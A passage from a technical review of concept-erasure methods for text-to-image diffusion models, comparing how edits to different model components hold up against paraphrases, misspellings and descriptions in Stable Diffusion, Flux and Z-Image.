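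After Kumari and colleagues ablated Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture, so they had to ablate that phrase too. A developer can only do this for wordings someone has already discovered.

Kumari and colleagues also tried training on noisy Van Gogh-style pictures that the original model had generated, instead of noisy pictures of ordinary paintings. In their samples, this version removed some famous paintings that the usual version couldn't remove without extra targets. It apparently edited the same cross-attention matrices, so generalization can change even when the edited component stays the same.

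The earlier rule for gradient steps suggests a reason. The training prompts' text vectors are the same in both versions, so "starry night painting" overlaps with them equally, but the errors that multiply those vectors come from different pictures. The error on a picture that already has swirling brushstrokes contains more information about how to remove them.

The gain was small on average. The new version did marginally better on styles and slightly worse on characters, where it damaged related concepts more. Still, ESD also trains on pictures of the target, which could explain part of the difference if ESD covers more descriptions than concept ablation does.

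The "starry night" failure occurs with the adapter method SPM as well as with concept ablation. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) used SPM to erase "Van Gogh style", but the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style.

### Training on more varied prompts

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, changed the training text of existing methods and kept the rest mostly the same. They argue that a name represents a concept too narrowly, because people can ask for the same thing in many contexts and wordings.

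For methods that train on the denoiser's predictions, Pham and colleagues add the same context to the target and the anchor, so the model learns to match "Henry Cavill waving" to "a man waving" instead of "Henry Cavill" to "a man". ChatGPT writes 20 such prompts per concept, and a recognition model checks that the original generator reliably generates the target from each one. The researchers add these prompts to ESD, adversarial preservation, AGE and ACE.

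UCE needed a different approach. It works directly on text vectors, and the vector for "Henry Cavill waving" also contains information about waving. Erasing the whole vector would damage other pictures of people waving. Pham and colleagues therefore mix a little of each context into the vectors of the name's tokens:

mixed vector = average over contexts of [α · name vector + (1 − α) · context vector]

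The contexts for an actor are phrases such as "a man" and "a human", which UCE also has to preserve. With α = 0.999, the mixed vector is 99.9% the original vector.

The clearest results come from erasing five objects at once, including churches and parachutes. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier's top five guesses included the object. "Varied" is the version trained with the new text. The scenes resemble the varied training prompts, such as a cassette player on a stage during band practice. The figures for other views average the results for close-up, mid-range and distant shots.

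| Method | Training text | Plain name | Name in a scene | Name with other views | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Usual | 6.6% | 35.6% | 26.9% | 63.4% |
| ESD | Varied | 30.8% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial preservation | Usual | 3.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 78.0% |
| Adversarial preservation | Varied | 30.4% | 10.8% | 13.6% | 92.2% |
| AGE | Usual | 18.6% | 42.8% | 38.7% | 93.5% |
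| AGE | Varied | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 76.1% |
| UCE | Usual | 13.6% | 14.0% | 9.6% | 82.7% |
| UCE | Varied | 12.4% | 9.2% | 8.7% | 80.6% |

The unedited model's top five always included the object, so these differences don't come from the baseline. With ESD, training on varied prompts cut the rate for scenes from 35.6% to 13.6% but raised it for the plain name from 6.6% to 30.8%. Adversarial preservation shows the same reversal. Both methods erased best on prompts like the ones they had trained on.

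Pham and colleagues say their versions with varied prompts preserve unrelated concepts better, and here that holds for ESD and adversarial preservation. UCE barely changed. AGE erased far more with varied prompts but also lost many more of the other objects, so it may simply have become a stronger edit.

Varied prompts also helped when Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once. A vision-language model rated how closely each picture resembled the celebrity, from 0 to 100. With ESD, the average score fell from 11.8 to 5.5 for the erased celebrities and rose from 31.7 to 46.2 for those the model should have kept. With UCE, the score for the erased celebrities fell from 4.5 to 2.8, but the score for the others fell too, from 31.4 to 24.4.

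The UCE result may have little to do with a richer representation of each celebrity. When Pham and colleagues mixed in random noise instead of contexts, UCE erased the celebrities equally well by the same rating (2.9) and preserved the others better (37.0). At least some of the gain must therefore come from something other than the meaning of the contexts.

A few extra prompts were enough for ESD. When Pham and colleagues erased only Henry Cavill, its score fell from 8.2 with its usual prompt to 0.35 with five varied prompts and 0.05 with 20 or 50. Very elaborate prompts worked less well. Pham and colleagues think the training signal is weaker when Cavill accounts for less of the picture, as with a prompt that also describes a bridge at dawn and a second man in a campaign T-shirt.

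### Do varied prompts help when the name is missing?

All these training prompts still contain the target's name, so they should help mainly with new combinations. Pham and colleagues tested whether these prompts also help with descriptions. After erasing Mario, the video game character, they asked for a short Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick mustache and blue overalls, in a Nintendo style. The next table gives resemblance to Mario before and after the change in training text, on the same scale from 0 to 100.

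| Method | Plain name | Name with another character | Description without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 → 8.4 | 17.3 → 33.1 | 77.3 → 84.6 |
| ESD | 9.8 → 0.5 | 17.9 → 6.0 | 48.5 → 59.1 |
| Adversarial preservation | 6.1 → 3.3 | 15.1 → 5.1 | 38.1 → 33.8 |
| AGE | 7.4 → 3.9 | 11.9 → 6.9 | 15.4 → 9.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.4 → 5.3 |

Training on varied prompts made ESD much better when the test prompt named Mario and worse when it only described him. UCE and ACE also got worse on the description, while adversarial preservation and AGE improved. Varying the scenes evidently doesn't replace varying the wording, since training prompts like "Mario fighting" still refer to Mario by name.

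The gaps between methods are much larger than the effect of the training prompts. With their usual training text, UCE scored 77.3 on the description of Mario and ACE scored 1.4, although both preserved other characters well (94.8 and 89.2). Pham and colleagues don't report how the unedited model does on these prompts, so the scores lack a baseline. The description is so detailed that any picture that follows it will look somewhat like Mario.

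In the nudity test, the component may have changed along with the prompts. Pham and colleagues write that they trained cross-attention instead of the layers outside it that earlier work usually trained, but they don't make clear whether the standard versions they compared against also edited cross-attention. Training on varied prompts such as "nudity man" and "nudity portrait" reduced the body parts detected after ESD from 377 to 212, compared with 743 for the unedited model. Standard ESD's 49% reduction is closer to ESD-x's result in earlier tests than to ESD-u's, which suggests that both versions edited cross-attention. If the standard version was ESD-u, however, the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the component.

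Training text also matters for methods that already train against rewordings. After erasing five objects, AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder, preserved 60.4% of other objects. Training with varied prompts raised this to 91.6%. The erased objects remained recognizable in only 1.0% of pictures without varied prompts and 2.6% with them.

### Training against rewordings

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the paraphrase problem earlier, in *Receler*. They argue that edits to W_K and W_V are vulnerable because they break the link between particular words and the image without the model learning that a jeep is a car. Their method trains only small eraser layers added after cross-attention, which increase the denoiser's size by 0.37%.

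Receler uses ESD's loss with two additions. The first protects the parts of the picture that don't contain the target. The attention maps for the target's name show roughly where it is, and training penalizes any adjustment outside that region:

(1/L) Σ ‖ o_l ⊙ (1 − M) ‖²

Here o_l is the eraser's output at layer l, L is the number of layers, and M is 1 where the target appears and 0 elsewhere. The other addition is adversarial training, which alternates between finding text inputs that still produce the target and training the erasers on them.

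To test this, Huang and colleagues erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a separate model and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrased prompts per class. One prompt for "airplane" describes a black stealth bomber over a desert at dusk. Some of the prompts may still contain the class name. As a baseline, an object detector found the target class in 87.9% of the unedited model's pictures from these prompts.

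ESD and UCE erased the plain names equally well, each reducing the share of pictures showing the target from 96.1% to 17.1%. With paraphrases, the target appeared in 39.9% of pictures for ESD and 42.4% for UCE. The ESD variant was probably ESD-u, because Huang and colleagues followed each method's recommended settings. If so, an edit outside cross-attention and an edit to W_K and W_V generalized almost equally when they erased the name equally. ESD also did more damage, preserving 75.9% of the other classes compared with UCE's 81.6%. The similar paraphrase rates are evidence against the claim that editing only W_K and W_V makes a method especially vulnerable to paraphrases, though the two methods also use different losses.

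With Receler, the target still appeared in 14.9% of pictures when the prompt used its plain name and 17.6% when the prompt paraphrased it. Receler was only slightly better than ESD and UCE on plain names, but more than twice as good on paraphrases. Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Weights trained | Training | Erased class, by paraphrase | Other classes kept |
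|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | ESD's loss | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers only | ESD's loss | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers only | ESD's loss and protected regions | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers only | ESD's loss and adversarial training | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Erasers only | ESD's loss and both additions | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Training the erasers instead of the whole model, with the same loss, lowered the rate on paraphrases by 4.5 percentage points. Changing how the erasers were trained lowered it by another 17.3 points. In this experiment, at least, changing the training method had about four times as much effect as changing which weights were trained.

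The comparison is imperfect because Huang and colleagues don't report how well each partial version erased the plain name, so some versions might just be stronger edits. The improvement from protecting regions is also surprising, because it adds no new wording. The protection may stop the erasers from lowering the loss by changing the background, and so force them to change the object itself.

### How much depends on the kind of concept?

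Fuchi and Takagi compared 11 methods on 18 concepts: six objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and four celebrities. For one score, they prompted the original and edited models with the target's name and measured how closely captions of the two models' pictures matched. For the other, they used prompts that suggest the target without naming it, most of which they had checked on the original model, and measured how similar the pictures themselves were. Both scores drop to zero if the target still appears in the edited model's picture, so higher is better. The next table averages each score over the 11 methods.

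| Kind of concept | Prompts with the name | Prompts without the name | Range across methods, without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.28–0.66 |
| Styles | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.18–0.58 |
| Characters and logos | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.43–0.69 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.48–0.75 |

Every method scored above 0.92 on the names of painters, characters and celebrities. Only some objects were harder. Many methods did very badly on "cat", "dog" or "frog", while "tench" (a fish), "gas pump" and "golf ball" caused little trouble.

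The breadth of a concept is a better explanation for how hard it is to erase than whether its name is a proper or common noun. "Tench" and "golf ball" are common nouns, yet they are also easy to erase. Cats come in many breeds, colors and settings, and the model was probably trained on far more pictures of them than of tench. A few hundred training steps may cover most of what the model learned about golf balls but only part of what it learned about cats.

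Some versions of these methods do erase cats, though. In tests by Huang and colleagues, ESD left a cat in only 14.0% of pictures generated from the plain name and 18.0% of those from paraphrases, compared with 44.0% and 81.3% for cars. Fuchi and Takagi reimplemented the methods and generated only five pictures per prompt, so their score for a particular animal could easily depend on their settings or on chance.

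Styles show the largest gap between names and indirect prompts. ESD scored 0.95 on painters' names but 0.18 without them, compared with 0.55 for celebrities without their names. Style scores on indirect prompts vary about as much across methods, but the highest is from SDD, which ruined pictures in general. Without SDD, they range from 0.18 to 0.42. By this measure, what a developer erases can matter more than which method they use.

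The score exaggerates some of these differences. If a prompt suggests a politician at a crowded rally, most of the picture can stay the same after the politician disappears, so the similarity will be high. Removing Van Gogh's style changes the whole picture, so even a perfect erasure would lower the similarity. Still, a component that does well on one kind of concept may not do well on another.

### An experiment that would isolate the component

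A fair test would start from one generator and fine-tune each of these components separately, using the same loss, prompts, anchor and training pictures: the token embeddings, an early encoder block, a late encoder block, cross-attention, the denoiser outside cross-attention, and the whole denoiser. The learning rate would have to differ between components, for the reason given above. The researchers would save each model at many points during training and compare versions that erase the name equally well, for example by 90% relative to the unedited model, rather than versions trained for the same number of steps.

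Researchers would also have to match the models on specificity, or how well they preserve related concepts. They could train each location several times, varying the weight on a loss term that preserves those concepts. For Van Gogh, they would then compare only models that erase his name by 90% and weaken Monet and other related painters by, say, 10%. Some locations may never reach that combination, which would also be a useful finding.

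The test prompts would include misspellings, synonyms, descriptions and new combinations, all kept out of training. The unedited model should produce the target in at least half of its pictures for each prompt. Distinguishing an edited model that still produces the target in 20% of pictures from one that does so in 30% takes about 290 independent pictures per model for each kind of prompt. Pictures from the same prompt tend to have the same result, so the researchers would need many prompts with a few pictures each.

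To compare the effect of the edited component with those of the loss and the training prompts, researchers could repeat the experiment with both ESD's loss and concept ablation's, and with two sets of training prompts. One set would contain only the concept's name, and the other would add aliases and descriptions different from those in the test. Six locations, two losses and two prompt sets make 24 models per concept. For 20 concepts of different kinds, that is 480 models, or about 40 hours of training at five minutes each, not counting any repeats for the preservation term. Generating and checking the images would take much longer.

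Several existing experiments contain parts of this design. Kumari and colleagues kept the loss and prompts fixed across three components that erased correctly spelled names about equally well, but the only unseen wording they scored was misspellings. The component clearly mattered there, since the token-embedding edit failed. Lu and colleagues compared ESD-x and ESD-u on synonyms and reported baselines, but ESD-u erased the names more thoroughly and damaged more of the other classes. Huang and colleagues applied ESD's loss to the whole model and to the erasers, tested both on paraphrases, and found similar specificity (75.2% and 77.4%). They did not report how well the two versions erased the plain names, so we can't tell how much of the 4.5-point difference came from the location.

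## Do the findings carry over to generators without separate cross-attention layers?

Nearly all the experiments so far used versions of Stable Diffusion in which the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. Three later open generators, Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and Z-Image, have no separate cross-attention layers. Researchers have adapted many erasure methods to these models but have mostly tested them on nudity or on prompts that name the target. Conclusions about how the choice of which component is edited affects erasure under other wordings in these models are therefore still largely inferred from the older ones.

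### Several encoders and joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 runs each prompt through three text encoders, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues explain in *EraseAnything++* (2026). Two are versions of CLIP, and the third is T5, a language model trained only on text. Flux uses T5 and the same CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its denoiser receives one vector per token from T5, but only a single vector for the whole prompt from CLIP, taken from the end marker. Flux combines that single vector with the time step to scale and shift the activations in each block.

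In T5, unlike in CLIP, a word's vector can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. Even the vector for "wheat" in "a wheat field by Van Gogh" can contain information about the painter, so some of that information may remain in the vector for every word of the prompt after the name is erased.

The denoiser in these models is a transformer that puts the text vectors and the image features into one sequence. Every position can then take information from every other, which is known as joint attention. With the queries and keys split by type, the attention scores form four groups:

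| | Text keys | Image keys |
|---|---|---|
| **Image queries** | Q_img·K_txtᵀ | Q_img·K_imgᵀ |
| **Text queries** | Q_txt·K_txtᵀ | Q_txt·K_imgᵀ |

The top left group serves the same function as the old cross-attention layers. In the bottom right group, text positions take in information from the partly formed picture, so the vectors for "Van Gogh" change from block to block and from one denoising step to the next. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no counterpart to this group, and its text vectors stay the same throughout generation.

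Flux begins with 19 dual-stream blocks, which have separate weight matrices for text and image. Its remaining 38 blocks are single-stream and use the same matrices for both. Z-Image also shares matrices between them.

### What becomes of the five edits

| Edit in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Closest equivalent in Flux | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token-embedding edit | Input vectors for the name's tokens in CLIP, T5 or both | – |
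| Encoder-weight edit | Layers inside CLIP, T5 or both | HiRM, in CLIP only |
| Cross-attention edit | The projection layers that bring in the text vectors, or the text-side keys and values of the dual-stream blocks | UCE for the first, MACE for the second |
| Non-cross-attention edit | No exact equivalent; the image-side weights of the dual-stream blocks come closest | – |
| Full-denoiser edit | All the transformer's weights | – |

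Flux has no attention layer that only brings in the prompt, but the small projection layers before its first block do only that. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), UCE and SPEED edit these layers in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The earlier formula for an unseen prompt's share of the change, (c · c′)/|c|², is exact at these layers because their input is still the encoder's fixed output. Editing the projection that receives T5's vectors is also equivalent to adding a linear step at the end of T5, so UCE on Flux is close to an encoder edit. The changed vectors then pass through dozens of blocks, and the formula no longer predicts what happens to them.

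*Concept Score Relearning* (2026), which adapts several older methods to Flux, moves MACE's edit to the text-side key and value matrices. Their input is the text's current state h, so the fraction becomes (h · h′)/|h|², which partly depends on the picture. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the squared length of h comes from the text and 30% from the picture. If a description has a similarity of 0.5 to "Van Gogh" in the text part and 0.9 in the picture part, the fraction is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 62%, compared with 50% for the text alone. Joint attention could therefore help a text-side edit cover descriptions, though nobody seems to have measured this overlap.

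Papers still use the names ESD-x and ESD-u for edits to Flux, although it has no separate cross-attention layers. ESD-u originally meant training all layers except cross-attention. *Concept Score Relearning* says this setting has no direct equivalent in Flux and approximates it by training Flux's attention weights, which is nearly the reverse. *SHIFT* (2026) runs ESD's official code on Flux in the "esd-x" setting. Flux results labeled "ESD-x" or "ESD-u" therefore can't simply be added to earlier comparisons of the two.

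*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) edits the layer that projects the text vectors into Z-Image's denoiser. It also compares applying the erasure loss to different sets of the prompt's vectors. Using only the concept's own tokens, without the end marker, kept the changes more local, with less effect on background and pose. This fits the earlier point that the end marker's vector encodes the wheat field as well as the painter. A loss that ignores the end marker might also cover fewer rewordings, but the comparison measures side effects and doesn't test this.

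### An edited CLIP encoder inside Flux

HiRM provides the most direct test of an encoder edit in a newer model. Lee and colleagues replaced Flux's CLIP encoder with the one that HiRM-R had edited to erase nudity, without any further training. They left T5 unchanged, so the denoiser still received T5's unaltered vectors for every word. Flux receives only one of the vectors that HiRM-R redirects, the end marker's.

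The next table compares how much each method reduced the share of nude pictures on the I2P prompts in the two generators. For ESD and concept ablation, Lee and colleagues followed *EraseAnything*, the 2025 method that Fan and colleagues later extended, in choosing which parts of Flux to train.

| Method | Part edited in Flux | Cut, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Cut, Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM-R | First block of CLIP | 95% | 28% |
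| DiffQuickFix | First layer of CLIP | 89% | 1% |
| UCE | Probably the text projections | 95% | 27% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 79% | 35% |
| Concept ablation | Denoiser | 94% | 59% |

Every method lost much of its effect on Flux. The unedited T5 is an obvious explanation for the two CLIP results, but UCE lost as much as HiRM-R without editing CLIP's layers. The low baseline may explain part of the drop, because unedited Flux produced only about 211 flagged pictures and an edit can't reliably remove the detector's false alarms. Editing T5 as well would show how much of the drop comes from leaving it unedited.

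Lee and colleagues describe HiRM-R's effect on Flux as a reduction of nearly 50%. That figure fits their results on prompts that attackers had optimized, but not the 28% on I2P.

The Flux experiments covered only nudity. Erasing a named style by editing CLIP alone would probably be harder. Given "a wheat field by Van Gogh", T5 still sends vectors for the painter's name to the denoiser, so the edit might fail even on the name it was trained to erase. Stable Diffusion 3 has one more text encoder than Flux that could supply the name.

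UCE's weak result on Flux matches sample images from Zhang and colleagues, who erased "cassette player", "church" and "golf ball". UCE often left recognizable traces of the object, while their own closed-form method replaced it with the anchor, such as a plain sphere for the golf ball. UCE was also weak on Stable Diffusion XL, which has cross-attention, so joint attention may not be the cause of the weak result on Flux.

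### When text and image share their weights

When text and image share weights, the matrices that process "nude" also process every patch of the picture, so fine-tuning them to suppress the word damages the picture too. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied ESD and EraseAnything directly to Z-Image, and the model collapsed into producing noise.

Their solution applies the edit only at text positions. If H contains the states of all positions and S_T is a matrix that keeps the text rows and sets the image rows to zero, the layer computes

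H W + S_T H ΔW

Image positions still use the original W, and text positions use W + ΔW. This recreates the separation that cross-attention used to provide, so no edit inside this framework directly changes how the model processes image features.

Jiang and colleagues trained all their fine-tuned baselines this way, including versions labeled ESD-x and ESD-u. They counted exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. They used everyday captions to measure FID and the CLIP score.

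| Method | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Z-Image Turbo | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| ESD-x | 381 | 31.44 | 27.65 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 31.96 | 27.13 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.75 | 30.48 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

ESD-x cut the count by 41% and ESD-u by 44%, whereas Bui and colleagues had found cuts of 39% and 68% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The gap nearly disappeared when both edits were confined to the text, as expected if ESD-u's earlier advantage came from changing the layers that process image features. This support is only indirect because the generator also changed, and it covers only one target, nudity.

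The training settings mattered more here than the label. Z-Erase combines an ESD-like loss, a loss that reduces attention to the target's tokens, and a loss that preserves other concepts. With only the ESD-like loss, it left 206 exposed body parts, far fewer than either ESD baseline. UCE's count was low mostly because it damaged the images, which had severe artifacts and matched everyday captions much less well.

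The attention loss also helped on prompts that often don't contain the target word, where Z-Erase left 161 body parts with the loss and 235 without it. Training the model to attend less to "nude" evidently changed its response to other prompts too.

### An extra key instead of new weights

Schechter, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*, leave Flux's weights unchanged and add one artificial token, the eraser, to every attention layer. The token's key determines which parts of the picture attend to it, and its value determines what those parts receive.

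To erase Spiderman, the developer first copies the key and value of "Spiderman" from each layer into an eraser. Training then adjusts only the eraser's keys and a scaling factor. One loss reduces attention to the word "Spiderman", a second keeps attention to the other words unchanged, and a third requires the model to reconstruct pictures of Spiderman. Because the eraser still has Spiderman's value during training, it learns to take over the name's role. At inference, the developer replaces that value with the value for "person", so the parts of the picture that would have become Spiderman become a person.

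The eraser is present for every prompt, so it could work on descriptions too, as long as the partly formed picture produces queries that match the eraser's key. But it has to compete with the words of the description for attention. Suppose that only the eraser and the name compete, and training has left the name with 5% of the attention. The eraser's exponentiated score is then 19 times the name's. If the queries stay the same and a description has five words that each score as high as the name did, those words would together receive 5/(19 + 5), or 21%, of the attention. That might be enough to produce Spiderman.

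Some test prompts described the concept instead of naming it. According to the supplement to *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*, all ten training prompts per concept contained the name. For each of the ten objects and ten characters, eight test prompts were supposed to name the concept and two to describe it, as in "A small white sphere used in a club-and-green sport" for a golf ball. For five celebrities, all eight test prompts used the name.

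The supplement gives an overall score of 0.141, apparently the share of pictures in which the target was still recognizable, and 0.20 for objects and characters. Two in ten of the object and character prompts were meant as descriptions, so a score of 0.20 could mean that the method erased every named target and failed on every description, or that it failed on a fifth of each.

Some of the descriptions are also poor tests. "Classic red-shorts Mickey" contains part of the erased concept's name, and "Retro cassette player" contains all of it. "Freshwater fish with fins", used for the tench, could produce many other fish even before erasure. The sample pictures do include spelling variants, and "mickey-mouse" and "mickeymouse" are among the prompts presented as successful erasures.

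### Misspellings and synonyms in the newer models

Misspellings can also bring back suppressed concepts in Flux and Z-Image. A simple way to suppress a concept is to find its name in the prompt and set all attention to those tokens to zero. Fan and colleagues show that this removes the concept from Flux's pictures, but that "soccerrs" and "Nikke" bring it back. Jiang and colleagues got the same result on Z-Image with "Applee" and "Eiffle". As with a token-embedding edit, the method misses the misspelled name because its tokens differ, though the evidence here consists only of sample pictures.

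Synonyms might be harder to cover in generators that use T5 than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP. Fan and colleagues compared T5's representation of "nude" with those of more than 30,000 vocabulary entries, and the three nearest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". If "naked" is much further away, a projection edit fitted to "nude" would change "naked" less than a similar edit would with CLIP. However, the ranking doesn't show how far away "naked" is, and synonyms may be closer together in T5's vectors for whole prompts than in those for single words.

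EraseAnything++ uses synonyms in training, but not as extra targets for erasure. It extracts attention features for the target word, such as "nude", for a synonym, such as "naked", and for several unrelated concepts. One of its losses is meant to make the features for "nude" less like those for "naked" and more like those for the unrelated concepts. (Minimizing the formula as printed would do the opposite, so its ratio is probably inverted.) The loss could achieve this by separating the two words while prompts with "naked" still produce nudity.

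No published test on these models yet appears to compare edits to different components using the same misspellings, synonyms or descriptions. Flux would suit this comparison because a developer could apply the same loss to CLIP, T5, the text projections, the text-side weights and the image-side weights in turn. The image-side edit would be the most interesting because it is the closest to ESD-u and the text-only framework for Z-Image excludes it.
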